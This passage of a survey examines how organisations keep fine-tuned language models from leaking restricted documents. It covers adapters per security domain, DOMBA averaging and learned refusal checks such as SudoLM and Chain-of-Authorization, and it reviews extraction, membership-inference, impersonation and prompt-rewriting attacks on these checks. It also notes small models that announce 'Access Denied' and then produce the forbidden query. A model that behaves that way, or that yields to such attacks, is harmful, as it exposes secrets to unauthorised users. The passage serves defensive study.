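Former intelligence officers have objected to the idea on the same grounds as Mehta. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) quotes Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, as saying that compartmentalisation "goes out the window" if every analyst's assistant has learned all of an agency's secrets. An analyst who works on Iraq could then ask for the real names of agents in Asia. Raymond now runs a company that prepares documents for retrieval systems, which keep secrets in a searchable library outside the model, so he has a commercial interest in this alternative. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, says that a model cannot do its job without learning too much.

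### What models reveal of their training data

Training raises the probability a model assigns to the text it learns from, for some passages so much that the model can reproduce them word for word. Carlini and colleagues showed this in 2021 on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They generated a large amount of text, picked out the passages most likely to be memorised, and recovered hundreds of exact passages, including people's names and contact details. Some of these appeared in only one training document each. They later found that memorisation grows with the size of the model, the number of copies of a passage in the training data, and the length of the prompt that leads into it. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from ChatGPT, although its developers had trained it further to behave as an assistant.

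Newer and larger models still memorise training text. In 2025 Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B, an openly released Meta model, had memorised a few books almost entirely, including the first Harry Potter novel, but not most of the books they tested. Popular novels appear many times on the web, so this result is weaker evidence that a model would memorise a memo that exists in one copy. Fine-tuning reduces the difference, because engineers often train a model on the same small collection of documents several times.

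An exact copy is also the easiest kind of leak to detect. In 2022, Ippolito and colleagues built a filter that blocked every verbatim match with the training data, but models still revealed the content in slightly altered form. Bhatt and colleagues extend the concern to paraphrase, as in their example of Bob and the pay policies. They reason that fine-tuning is supposed to make a model absorb what its documents have in common, but they do not measure how often such leaks happen. Still, an organisation that fine-tunes a model to give useful answers about its own affairs can hardly assume that only users with the right clearance will get them.

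Even the presence of a document in the training data can be sensitive. In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has a document, or a guess at one, and looks for signs that the model was trained on it, such as an unusually high probability assigned to its text. A positive result could confirm that a report on a particular site exists, even if it reveals no new text to the attacker.

Engineers can try to prevent leaks before, during or after training. Before training, they can delete repeated passages, remove personal details or add noise to the text. During training, they can use regularisation, which penalises a model for fitting its examples too closely. Afterwards, they can scan replies for patterns such as account numbers. Bhatt and colleagues object that each of these measures only lowers the chance of a leak. Removing names and addresses leaves a merger plan intact, and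 enough regularisation to suppress the plan would also make the model useless to the people who are allowed to know about it. A scanner cannot trace a sentence back to the training documents behind it, so it cannot determine whether the reader was allowed to see them.

### Why differential privacy does not fit

Differential privacy comes with a mathematical guarantee, which makes it the strongest candidate among the training methods. It adds carefully measured randomness to training so that no single record has much influence on the result. In its simplest form, a training procedure A is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets X and X′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible trained models,

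P[A(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[A(X′) ∈ S].

Under differential privacy with ε = 0.1, adding or removing one patient's record can change the probability of any outcome of training by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.11. A hospital that wants a model to learn how a disease progresses without learning about any one patient has good reason to use differential privacy.

An organisation's secrets rarely sit in one record. Suppose 200 reports in the Nuclear compartment mention the location of a reactor. To compare a model trained with those reports to one trained without them, the inequality has to be applied 200 times, once for each report, and the factors multiply:

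P[A(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^(200ε) × P[A(X′) ∈ S].

With ε = 0.1 the factor is e²⁰, or about 485 million, which is practically no protection. To bring it back to 1.11 for the whole group, the engineers would need ε = 0.0005 for each record, which requires far more noise. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that protecting groups of this size degrades a model so much that nobody would deploy it. They add that even for single records, companies often have to choose a large ε to keep the model useful.

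A better method of adding noise would not remove the difficulty, because differential privacy applies to the trained model, which all users share. Ben is supposed to learn where the reactor is and Ann is not. A procedure that hides the location from Ann by keeping it out of the weights also hides it from Ben. To serve both, the system has to give them different weights or supply the location to Ben in some other way.

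### The all-documents principle

Bhatt and colleagues at Microsoft propose a rule that needs no estimate of what a model remembers. If an organisation fine-tunes a public model on a set of documents, a user may have the resulting model only if that user is authorised to read every document. They prove that, under this rule, access to the model gives a user no unauthorised information. If Ben may read all the documents, D1, D2 and D3, he could have trained the same model himself with enough computing power, because the base model is public. Giving him the model therefore reveals nothing that he could not have worked out from material he was already entitled to see.

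Where every document has a label, this condition is the same as the Bell–LaPadula one, because a clearance dominates the join of several labels exactly when it dominates each of them. Most companies don't have such labels but do have access control lists, which record the people and groups that may open each file. Bhatt and colleagues state their rule in terms of these lists. The rule therefore works with ordinary office software, but the lists are discretionary. If the owner of D2 carelessly shares it with the whole company, the rule allows a model for the whole company to be trained on D2.

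The proof also assumes that anyone allowed to read every document is allowed to know whatever follows from them together. It therefore does not cover compilations that need a higher label than their parts, and somebody has to judge whether a fine-tuned model is such a compilation.

When several people are in one conversation, the system may use only a model whose training documents all of them are allowed to read. If one participant is from outside the company, there may be no such model, and the system must then use the public one.

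### Choosing the users and the documents

A company that fine-tunes one model on all its documents may have no employee who is allowed to use it. Training only on documents open to all staff produces a model everyone can use, but may leave out most of what would make it useful. A separate model for each employee could learn from everything that employee is allowed to see, but would be prohibitively expensive. Bhatt and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between entity coverage, the share of users or groups who get the model, and document coverage, the share of documents it learns from.

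They treat the choice as a graph problem, in which a line connects each user to every document that user may read. A biclique is a set of users and a set of documents in which every user is connected to every document. By the all-documents principle, a model trained on a biclique's documents is safe to give to its users. The number of lines in a biclique is the number of users multiplied by the number of documents, so scoring bicliques by their lines favors both more users and more documents.

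In the running example, Ann may read D1 and D3, Ben may read all three documents, and Cara may read D3. Three bicliques cannot grow, because adding any other user or document would include a forbidden pair:

| Users who get the model | Training documents | Permitted user-document pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben | D1 and D3 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Ben | D1, D2 and D3 | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| Ann, Ben and Cara | D3 | 3 × 1 = 3 |

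The model for Ann and Ben scores highest, but it leaves out Cara and never learns from D2, which Ben is entitled to see. This is the wrong choice if the organisation's main purpose is nuclear work, but the score does not reflect that, because counting pairs treats all documents as equally valuable. The count also treats a group of 5,000 people as one entity if they appear on the access lists as a group. Bhatt and colleagues suggest weighting important users and documents as a later improvement.

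If an administrator names the intended users, the program only has to go through the documents once and keep those that all of these users may read. If the administrator has no preference, the program has to find the biclique with the most lines. This problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case in a manageable time. Thirty users form more than a billion possible groups, and an organisation may have thousands of users. Exact search methods exist, but they are slow on graphs with many connections, which are common in companies.

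Bhatt and colleagues therefore use a shortcut. Their program takes each distinct access list in turn as a starting group and performs three steps:

1. It collects every document that the whole group may read.
2. It adds any other user who may read all of those documents.
3. It discards the result if it has too few users or documents, and otherwise records the number of pairs.

The program then returns the result with the most pairs. In the example, the list for D1 contains Ann and Ben. The program collects D1 and D3, finds nobody else who may read both, and records four pairs. The lists for D2 and D3 produce the other two rows of the table. The number of comparisons grows roughly with the number of distinct lists multiplied by the number of documents, so a company with a million files and 500 distinct lists needs about 500 million.

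The shortcut finds the best biclique if that biclique's users exactly match one of the existing access lists. Bhatt and colleagues expect this to be common, because in a typical company a few groups govern access to a great many files. It can fail when people share files one at a time. Suppose Ann and Ben may both read three files, and each file also has a third reader who may read only that file. The best choice is Ann and Ben with all three files, which gives six user-file pairs. The program starts from each file's list of three readers, finds only one file that all three may read, and records three pairs each time. It never tests Ann and Ben alone. A poor choice makes the model less useful but does not cause a leak, because every result is still a biclique.

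Microsoft sells a first version of this method as part of Copilot Tuning, a product that lets large customers fine-tune models on their own files. Bhatt and colleagues do not report how many users and documents a typical customer's model covers. Those numbers probably affect whether customers find the product worthwhile, but they do not affect the security argument.

### A separate adapter for each domain

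A biclique produces one model for one group and leaves everyone else with the public model. An organisation can serve more people if it divides its records into security domains by the credentials they require and trains an adapter for each domain. *Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) develops this approach for companies whose staff have different access rights.

Adapters make this practical. In the most common kind, called LoRA, engineers freeze a large table of weights W and learn a correction to it, which they store as the product of two thin tables, B and A. The adapted model then uses W + BA in place of W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1 per cent as many. A server can keep one copy of W in memory and apply a different correction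 to each request.

Jayaraman and colleagues offer three ways to match adapters to credentials:

- **Activate** trains one adapter per domain and switches on the one that the user's credentials allow. Ann gets the Crypto adapter, and Cara gets the base model alone.
- **Merge** also trains one adapter per domain, and it combines the adapters of a user who has access to several. Ben gets a blend of Crypto and Nuclear.
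- **Union** trains a new adapter on the pooled records of each combination of domains. Ben gets an adapter that learned from Crypto and Nuclear records together.

All three follow the all-documents principle, provided that the server never applies an adapter to a request from someone who lacks access to its training records. They differ in quality and in the resources they need. Union may need up to 2ⁿ adapters for n domains, or 1,024 for ten domains, counting the empty combination. In practice, only the combinations that users actually hold need adapters, and Sandhu's military example suggests that these may be few. Adding a document still takes more retraining under union, because engineers have to retrain every adapter whose combination includes the document's domain.

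### What an audit of the adapters can show

Jayaraman and colleagues also want a way to check a finished system from outside. They define access advantage as the difference between a system's performance on domains the user's credentials unlock and its performance on domains those credentials don't unlock. They measure it in two ways.

The Domain Distinguishability Index uses membership inference. An auditor logs in with one set of credentials and runs an attack that tries to tell records in the open domains from records in the closed ones by looking for signs that the model was trained on them. If the attack separates them well, the credentials are making a difference. The Utility Gap Index is the difference between the quality scores of the model's answers about open domains and about closed ones. A gap of zero means that the credentials made no difference to the answers, either because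 everything leaked or because the adapters added nothing to what the model had learned.

The tests covered five public datasets, including news reports, biomedical questions and SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions. Jayaraman and colleagues report that their three methods were effective, and they also tested whether the two indices are valid measures of access control.

The gap in answer quality reflects both how much the adapters taught the model and how well the system withheld it, so a larger gap does not by itself mean better security. All three methods keep a closed domain's adapter out of the computation entirely, so none of them can leak what only that adapter has learned.

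Two invented systems show the problem. The first scores 0.90 on open domains and 0.30 on closed ones, a gap of 0.60. The second scores 0.25 and 0.05, a gap of 0.20. If the base model alone would score 0.05 on the closed questions, the first system leaks a good deal despite its larger gap, and the second leaks nothing measurable. An auditor therefore needs a third score, from a model that never trained on the closed domain. If the test set is public, the base model may also have seen the answers in its original training, in which case a correct answer about a closed domain is not evidence about the adapters.

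Both indices are also averages over the records and questions that the auditor tried, so a system could have an excellent score and still reveal one agent's name to a user who found the right prompt. A failed membership attack may mean only that the attack was weak. The assurance that Ann cannot get D2 comes from the rule that selects the adapter. An audit is useful mainly for catching mistakes in how engineers implemented that rule, such as a server that applies the wrong adapter when it is busy.

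That rule depends in turn on the credentials. The guarantee assumes that nobody has tampered with them between the login system and the program that selects the adapter. If Cara steals Ben's session, the server will follow the rule and still give her Ben's adapter. The selecting program must also take the credentials from the login system and never from the conversation, or Cara could get access to Nuclear data by typing that she has a Nuclear clearance.

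### Combining adapters without crossing domains

Other designs use the same separation and differ mainly in how they choose and combine the parts. AdapterSwap, which Fleshman and colleagues proposed in 2024, sorts a collection into groups by access rights, trains an adapter on each group and, for each question, combines the adapters the user is allowed to use. It also makes deletion practical, because if a court orders a company to remove a document, engineers retrain only one small adapter.

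AC-LoRA (Lazier et al., 2025) stores each adapter with numerical representations of the documents it was trained on. It compares the user's question with these representations, picks the most relevant adapters that the user is permitted to use, and weights their contributions by relevance. Because the representations come from restricted documents, they need the same labels as those documents. If the program discards the forbidden adapters before it ranks the rest, Ann gets the same result whether or not the Nuclear adapter exists. If it ranks all of them first and then removes the forbidden ones, a question about reactors might return fewer adapters than usual, and Ann could infer that a relevant forbidden adapter exists.

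Tiwari and colleagues built the separation into the model's architecture in 2024. Their model contains expert modules, which are blocks of weights that can run or stay idle. Data from one security domain can influence only one expert, and the access policy determines which experts run for each user. Engineers must train any part that all users share, including the part that combines the experts, only on data that all users may see. If they trained a shared part on D2, that part and every reply that depended on it would carry D2's label.

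Adapters that work well alone may work badly together. Suppose a value inside the model should be 5 for questions on a certain subject, and the base model produces 2. The Crypto and Nuclear adapters, trained separately, each learn to add 3. When Ben's request switches on both, the value becomes 8. Averaging the two corrections would fix this case, but it would halve any correction that only one adapter had learned. PermDoRA, published in 2026, deals with such interference between permissioned adapters. Interference makes Ben's answers worse but exposes nothing to Ann, so a designer who cannot eliminate it has to choose between lower quality under merge and the extra training runs that union requires.

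### Averaging two models to suppress secrets

DOMBA (double model balancing), proposed by Segal, Shabtai and Elovici in 2024, gives up strict separation so that everyone can use one system trained on the whole collection. The engineers divide the security domains into two halves and train one model on each. To write a reply, the system takes both models' probabilities for every possible next word and combines them with a min-bounded average, which can never be much larger than the smaller of its two inputs. A word therefore gets a high probability only if it is likely under both models. Since the records of any one domain are all in the same half, the other model has not learned that domain's secrets and assigns them low probabilities, which makes them unlikely to appear in a reply.

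The harmonic mean of p and q, 2pq/(p + q), is an average of this kind. Suppose Cara asks what cools the reactor described in D2. One model trained on the Nuclear domain and the other on the Crypto domain, and for simplicity only three words are possible:

| Next word | Nuclear model | Crypto model | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean | Rescaled to total 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sodium | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.039 | 0.18 |
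| water | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.145 | 0.66 |
| gas | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.036 | 0.16 |

The harmonic mean makes "water" the most likely word, as it would be for a model that was never trained on D2, whereas an ordinary average would favor the secret answer, "sodium".

A bound on the exposure follows from the arithmetic. The harmonic mean is at most twice the smaller input, because 2pq/(p + q) is the smaller input multiplied by 2 × max(p, q)/(p + q), and that last fraction cannot exceed 1. Rescaling divides by Z, the total of the harmonic means over all words, which gives

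P(word) ≤ (2/Z) × min(p, q).

At least one of the two models was not trained on the secret, so a secret word can be at most 2/Z times as likely as it would be under that model. Where the models agree completely, Z is 1 and the factor is 2. In the table, Z is 0.221, so the factor is about 9, and the probability of "sodium" rises from 0.02 to 0.18. In this simple version, the bound is loosest where the models disagree most, which tends to be where one of them was trained on a secret. The factors also multiply across the words of a phrase.

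DOMBA can protect a secret that appears in 200 reports about one reactor, a case where differential privacy fails, as long as all the reports are in the same half. It fails if the secret also appears in the other half, for example if a Crypto report mentions the coolant, because both models will then have learned it. Segal and colleagues report that the combined model is about as useful as one trained on everything without protection. That usefulness comes from knowledge that the two halves share, such as the organisation's vocabulary and the form of its reports. The combined model suppresses the word "sodium" even for Ben, who is cleared for D2, so he needs another source for facts specific to his compartments.

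DOMBA also gives a different kind of guarantee from the adapters. Ann's requests never run through the Nuclear adapter, however many she makes, whereas DOMBA runs every request through weights trained on D2 and limits how much of D2 reaches the reply. Under the Bell–LaPadula rules, the reply would still carry D2's label, and the averaging step would need an exemption as a trusted subject. That step is a short formula that an evaluator can read, but somebody would have to decide whether a factor of 9 is acceptable for this secret.

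### Wrong labels and changing permissions

Every method that separates data by domain relies on a record of who may read what, and Pentagon officials consider that record unreliable. In a memo of 5 October 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg blamed outdated procedures for incorrect classifications and ordered a trial of AI tools to help classify and declassify documents. Executive Gov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* adds that an Air Force notice in August described high error rates and frequent overclassification.

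A label that is too high keeps a document out of models that could have used it, or bars people from a model they should have been able to use. A label that is too low lets the document into the training data of a model used by people without the proper clearance. On a file server, raising the label stops those people from opening the file again, but it does not remove what a model has already learned from the document. The organisation has to withdraw the model or adapter and train it again.

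Permissions also change when nobody has made a mistake. If Ann leaves the Crypto project, she must lose access to the model trained on D1 and D3, even though D3 is public. Bhatt and colleagues leave changing and incorrect access lists to future work. A partial solution is to store a list of the training documents with each set of weights and check it against the user's current permissions at the start of every session. Ann would then lose access to the model at her next session. The check can't take back answers she has already received, just as a file server can't take back a document she has read.

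A department that had trained its secrets into adapters would also lose that work if it changed supplier, because an adapter works only with the base model it was trained for. The department would have to train every adapter again for each new supplier, whereas a library of documents outside the model would need much less work. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports such a change at the Pentagon, whose research chief said in September 2026 that about 90 per cent of its classified work had moved from Anthropic's models to those of other companies. The move followed a dispute over restrictions on the use of the models, and the research chief wanted several suppliers from then on.

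## Models trained to check the user's clearance

Separate adapters keep D2 out of every computation that Ann starts. Several research groups have instead trained one set of weights on everything, including D2, and trained the model to answer Ben's questions about the reactor but refuse Ann's. The organisation then maintains one model instead of many. But every reply comes from weights trained on D2, so the model has to be a trusted subject under the Bell–LaPadula rules, and the evidence for trusting it is how often it refused in tests.

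### A role stated in the prompt

In the simplest version, the operator writes the user's role and the access rules into the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's question, and relies on the model to follow the rules. The model itself is not changed.

In *PERMIT*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on MedicalSys, a collection of about 16,000 hospital documents for four kinds of staff. Each kind had four permission levels, and each level gave access to certain fields of a record. Without access rules, the two models they tested disclosed restricted information in about 97 per cent of cases. With rules in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B did so in 9.0 per cent of cases and the similarly sized Qwen2.5-7B in 42.2 per cent. Qwen's score for correct facts in answers to permitted questions also fell from 0.77 to 0.54. An operator therefore can't assume that rules that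 work with one model will work with another.

### A secret key

In *SudoLM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained models to release certain knowledge only when the system prompt contains a secret key. The key is a string of ten random tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). It works like a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, except that the model's owner plants it.

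The owner first decides which knowledge is privileged. Each training question comes with two responses, a detailed answer and a refusal. If the question is privileged and the key is present, the preferred response is the answer. If the key is absent, it is the refusal. For public questions it is always the answer. Training then minimises

loss = −log σ(β × [log(f(w)/f₀(w)) − log(f(l)/f₀(l))]),

where w is the preferred response and l the rejected one. The model now gives a response the probability f, and gave it f₀ before this training. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that limits how far the model drifts from its starting point. The loss falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one.

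Liu and colleagues applied this to Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B in two experiments. The first treated medicine as the privileged knowledge and used about 7,300 patient questions with doctors' replies. The second used TOFU, a set of 200 biographies of invented authors with 20 questions each, and treated the facts about 20 of the authors as privileged. With the key, the Llama 3 version answered medical questions about as well as a model fine-tuned without restrictions. GPT-4 scored them 92.5 and 91.8, respectively.

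They summarise access control with an F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of the model's answers that went to legitimate requests, and recall R is the share of legitimate requests that it answered. Llama 3 scored 97.06 out of 100 on the biographies. But a model that ignores the key and answers everybody scores 95.24, because about 4,000 of the 4,400 test requests were legitimate.

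The rate of wrongful disclosure can be calculated from the other reported figures. With an accuracy of 94.75 per cent on 4,400 requests, the model made 231 mistakes. Its recall of 95.30 per cent means that 188 of these were refusals of legitimate requests. The other 43 were answers to privileged questions asked without the key, or about 11 per cent of the 400 such questions. The same calculation gives about 17 per cent for Llama 2 7B and 1 per cent for Llama 2 13B. In the medical experiment, the rate was below 1 per cent for all three models.

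The difference is probably because a medical question is easy to recognise, whereas a question about a privileged author looks just like one about any other author. An organisation's secrets are often hard to recognise too. For example, a memo in the Nuclear compartment may look much like an unclassified one about the same site.

The method also has only two levels and one fixed key. It can separate Cara from Ben, but it cannot give Ann the Crypto material while withholding the Nuclear material. If the key leaks, the owner has to replace it by retraining the model.

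### A signal hidden in the wording

Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2025), in *sudoLLM*, avoid giving users a key at all. The server marks each query itself, after the user has logged in, by rewording it:

1. The designers leave the 500 most common words available to everyone. They divide the tokens for rarer words at random into two lists, one for authorised experts and one for everyone else.
2. When a query arrives, a small language model rewords it. It subtracts 10 from the score of every token on the wrong list, which divides that token's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.
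3. The main model receives only the reworded query. Its training has taught it to answer restricted questions in the experts' vocabulary and to refuse them in the other.

In one of their examples, the expert's version of a physics question uses "essential" where the other version uses "necessary". A user who imitates the experts' vocabulary gains nothing, because the server rewords that query too. The word lists therefore don't have to be secret, but the login system must still be secure.

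Saha and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini on 6,000 questions, each in two versions. Medicine and law were restricted, and general trivia was open to all. Across six test sets, the fine-tuned GPT-4o refused between 99.8 and 100 per cent of restricted questions from unauthorised users, compared with between 46.8 and 100 per cent when it was given only instructions.

They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same questions without the rewording. That version refused every unauthorised question from the two sources it had trained on, but only 1 per cent of those from a different medical exam. It had learned to recognise a type of question rather than a restricted subject. The hidden signal largely fixed this for GPT-4o but not for GPT-4.1-mini, which still answered 43 per cent of the unauthorised questions in one medical set. The effect on experts was small on most tests, though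 GPT-4o wrongly refused them 15 per cent of the questions in a legal benchmark.

### Writing out the permission check

Neither SudoLM nor sudoLLM shows why the model answered or refused. *Chain-of-Authorization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write out an access decision before it does anything else. The server puts the user's permission labels in the system prompt and attaches labels to retrieved documents and tools. The model writes which permissions the request needs, which ones the user holds and whether they match, then answers or refuses.

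The training examples include users who hold every permission needed, users who hold some permission but not the right one, like Ann when she asks about D2, and users who hold none, like Cara. The engineers fine-tune an adapter on the complete sequence of check and response.

Li and colleagues tested Qwen3-1.7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on five test sets covering knowledge in the models' weights, knowledge in supplied documents, and tool use. The number of permission labels ranged from a handful for phone actions to 1,234 for a collection of medical papers. The models refused nearly 100 per cent of unauthorised requests. For authorised users, they got 95 to 96 per cent of phone actions right, about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning, but scored up to 10 percentage points lower on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

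In a further experiment, Li and colleagues inserted a false statement into the written check, for example that an authorised user's permission did not match. The refusal rate rose from 0 to 100 per cent. The response therefore depends on the written check, so an auditor can see where a wrong decision came from. The result also suggests that a mistaken "match" would release the answer, though the reported experiment tested only false refusals.

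This written check compares labels with a simple set test, which a few lines of ordinary code could perform without error. If a document or tool already has a label, the code can run before the model has access to it. The model is needed only to judge which permission a question about its own stored knowledge requires, and nothing outside the model can verify that judgement.

### Steering the model's activations

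Two other designs change the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer while processing text, and leave its weights unchanged. Both are based on the observation that the same question produces measurably different activations when the prompt assigns the user a different permission.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, train nothing in the model. They run sample questions for each permission class and average the activations at a few middle layers. The average for class p is its anchor, c_p. When a user of that class asks a question, the system measures how far the activations h lie from c_p. If the distance is small, the model answers normally, and if it is very large, the system refuses. In between, the system changes the activations to

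h + α(c_p − h) − β Σ(c_j − h),

where the sum runs over the classes that the user lacks. The α term pulls the activations towards the user's own anchor, and the β term pushes them away from the others. The pull is much stronger, with α = 0.6 and β = 0.02.

The test used Llama 3 8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 7B on 11,000 synthetic questions for five company departments. With rules in the prompt, the violation rate was 1.8 to 3.3 per cent, and steering reduced it to 0.5 to 0.9 per cent. A separate model judged that 75 to 84 per cent of the steered replies satisfied the user's legitimate request. The violation rate counts restricted departmental terms in the reply, so it could miss a secret paraphrased in ordinary words.

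Permit, the method of Sun and colleagues, trains a small correction. They found that 13 directions, out of the 3,584 dimensions in Qwen2.5-7B's activations, accounted for 80 per cent of the variation between permissions. Permit therefore learns a table R that picks out a few such directions, and a small adjustment (W, b) for each permission. With z = Rh, it replaces h with

h + αRᵀ(Wz + b − z).

The method leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, which is meant to preserve the model's general abilities. On the hospital records, the better of two versions disclosed restricted information in 0.0 per cent of cases with Llama and 2.5 per cent with Qwen. The score for correct facts was about 0.8 for both models, so the low leakage did not come from refusing everything.

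### Prompting, verification and fine-tuning compared

These results come from different data and definitions of a leak, so they can't be used to rank the methods. In *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Findings of EACL 2026), Klisura, Khoury and colleagues compared three strategies on the same task, in which the model must either translate a user's English question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases, or deny access. They took two collections of databases, Spider and BIRD, and gave each database four roles with permissions for particular tables and columns. An ordinary program computed the correct decision in each case.

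The first strategy gives one model the question and the access policy and asks for a decision. In the second, one model writes the query and another checks it against the policy. The third fine-tunes a model on correct decisions, using Spider only. The table gives the best F1 score for refusals that any model achieved:

| Strategy | Spider | BIRD |
|---|---|---|
| One prompted model | 0.832 | 0.780 |
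| One model writes, another checks | 0.883 | 0.852 |
| Fine-tuned on Spider | 0.933 | 0.663 |

Fine-tuning was the best strategy on the kind of database it was trained for and the worst on the other kind, much as GPT-4o's refusals failed on an unfamiliar exam. An organisation that fine-tunes a model on its current databases would have to retest the model whenever new ones are added. Asking models to reason step by step helped both of the other strategies, which supports the idea behind Chain-of-Authorization.

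All three got worse as policies grew from about 2,700 characters to about 22,700. For the two-model strategy, Klisura and colleagues report that wrongful permits rose from 5.5 to 33.0 per cent. The 33.0 per cent figure is doubtful, because they also report that the system caught 97.4 per cent of forbidden requests under long policies, which would mean it wrongly permitted only 2.6 per cent. The F1 score fell from 0.90 to 0.69, so the decline in performance is clearer than its effect on leakage.

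They also noticed that small models sometimes wrote "Access Denied" and then produced the forbidden query. The Chain-of-Authorization evaluation could miss similar failures, because Li and colleagues counted any reply containing the word "Sorry" as a refusal.

### Tests against attackers

Klisura and colleagues did not test an attacker. The others did, but mostly with prompts fixed in advance:

| Design | Attack tested | Success with rules or instructions in the prompt only | Success against the design |
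|---|---|---|---|
| SudoLM | random wrong keys | not tested | 0% |
| sudoLLM, GPT-4o | pressing the model to continue a forbidden answer | 7–21% | under 1% |
| sudoLLM, GPT-4.1-mini | the same | 60–92% | 23–44% |
| Chain-of-Authorization | seven kinds of fixed prompt and one automated search | not tested | 0–9% |
| Activation anchors | impersonation and disguised instructions | 28–31% | 8–10% |
| Permit, Llama only | impersonation and orders to ignore the rules | 14% | 1% |

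The SudoLM test provides little evidence of how well the model would resist an attacker. Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁵ possible ten-token keys, and nobody would try to guess one. An attacker would rephrase the question instead, and Liu and colleagues did not report testing that.

Only Li and colleagues report an attack that adapted to the model's behaviour. After each failure, a second model rewrote the request, guided by a third model that scored the attempts. The attack succeeded against Chain-of-Authorization less than 1 per cent of the time. This was a weak test, because the same attack did worse than plain questions against a version of SudoLM that Li and colleagues had altered to use permission labels instead of a secret key. When users held the wrong permission, that version answered between 79 and 100 per cent of plain questions but at most 13 per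 cent of the rewritten ones. None of the groups reports an attacker who studied the particular defence and designed prompts to defeat it.

### Whether a learned refusal is access control

Critics hold that a system enforces an access rule only if it does so for every request. Bhatt and colleagues demand deterministic defences, which rules out all five designs, since each depends on how a model responds to wording that nobody has tested. Klisura and colleagues are more favourable to learned checks, but they conclude that "independent checks remain necessary" for sensitive data. In their experiment, the program that produced the correct decisions was an independent check.

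Defenders reply that separation is often impractical. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model's knowledge is spread across the whole network and mixed with its general abilities, so engineers cannot remove one department's knowledge without damaging the rest. Liu and colleagues add that separate models are costly to train and maintain, and that a filter on a single model's output may reject a whole reply because part of it is restricted.

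The argument from entanglement is sound for a model that has already learned from all the documents. It is weaker against separate adapters, which never mix the documents. It also counts against learned refusals, because nobody can confirm that the refusals cover everything the model learned from D2 if that information can't all be found in the weights.

The defenders' better argument is that these checks reduce accidental disclosure. Suppose a model correctly refuses 99 per cent of unauthorised queries. Over 100,000 such queries, it makes

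100,000 × 0.01 = 1,000

wrongful disclosures. If the people asking are like Ann, who has no wish to see D2, this is a great improvement on the 42,200 that Qwen's rate with rules in the prompt would produce. It is still 1,000 breaches, and a file server with correct permissions would have none.

The 99 per cent refusal rate does little to stop someone like Cara. A test estimates the average probability that the model discloses a secret over the questions the testers chose, but an attacker chooses her own questions and needs only one that is likely to work. Suppose one phrasing in every hundred always works and the other 99 never do. The average refusal rate is 99 per cent, but once Cara finds a phrasing that works, she succeeds every time she uses it.

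Li and colleagues' results for the altered SudoLM show how much wording can matter. When users without permission put the same questions to the Mistral 7B version, they got past the check 18 per cent of the time by asking plainly, 66 per cent with one fixed change of style, and never with another standard attack. An average over these rates would depend on how many prompts of each kind the testers included.

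A model with a perfect test score could still leak many times in heavy use. Li and colleagues' attack tests used about 730 questions. If a model refuses all of them, the true disclosure rate for questions of that kind could still be as high as 0.4 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. That would be 400 disclosures in 100,000 queries, and attackers could raise the rate by finding better prompts. The models in all these studies were small or, by late 2026, old. Newer ones may follow access rules more reliably, but a higher average score would not answer the objection about attackers.

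Some designers make weaker claims than the ones critics attack. Saha and colleagues present their method as an additional layer of security. Sun and colleagues disclaim any formal guarantee and say that Permit should strengthen existing access control rather than replace it. Li and colleagues go further and offer their method as a blueprint for secure systems, which their tests do not justify.

A learned check can be worth adding even where a database enforces every permission. In a simulation by Klisura and colleagues, an assistant without such a check kept rewriting queries that the database would always reject. Checking permissions first cut the number of model calls for 2,000 requests from 5,168 to 2,734. When the check wrongly permits a query, the database still refuses it, and the mistake wastes some computing time.

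That arrangement cannot be used for a general skill such as finding software flaws, because the skill is not stored in a database. The case for learned refusals is stronger in such cases.

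## Access tiers for dangerous capabilities

A developer can restrict a skill, such as breaking into computers, only by limiting what each customer may have the model do, because there is no document to lock away. Anthropic and OpenAI both did this with their strongest models in 2026. Each company gives the public a version that blocks the riskiest work in computer security and biology, and gives people it has vetted a version that allows more of it.

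### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the two have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. For computer security, Fable's safeguards work in three steps:

1. A probe reads the model's internal activations on every request and flags anything that looks related to hacking.
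2. A separate language model, trained as a classifier, examines the flagged conversations. Its verdict and the probe's together determine whether the system blocks a conversation.
3. On most interfaces, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 then answers in Fable's place.

When tested on turning known Firefox crashes into working attacks, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 trials with all safeguards off, and Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 131. Fable's filters fired so consistently on similar tests that Anthropic considers Fable no better at hacking than Opus 4.8.

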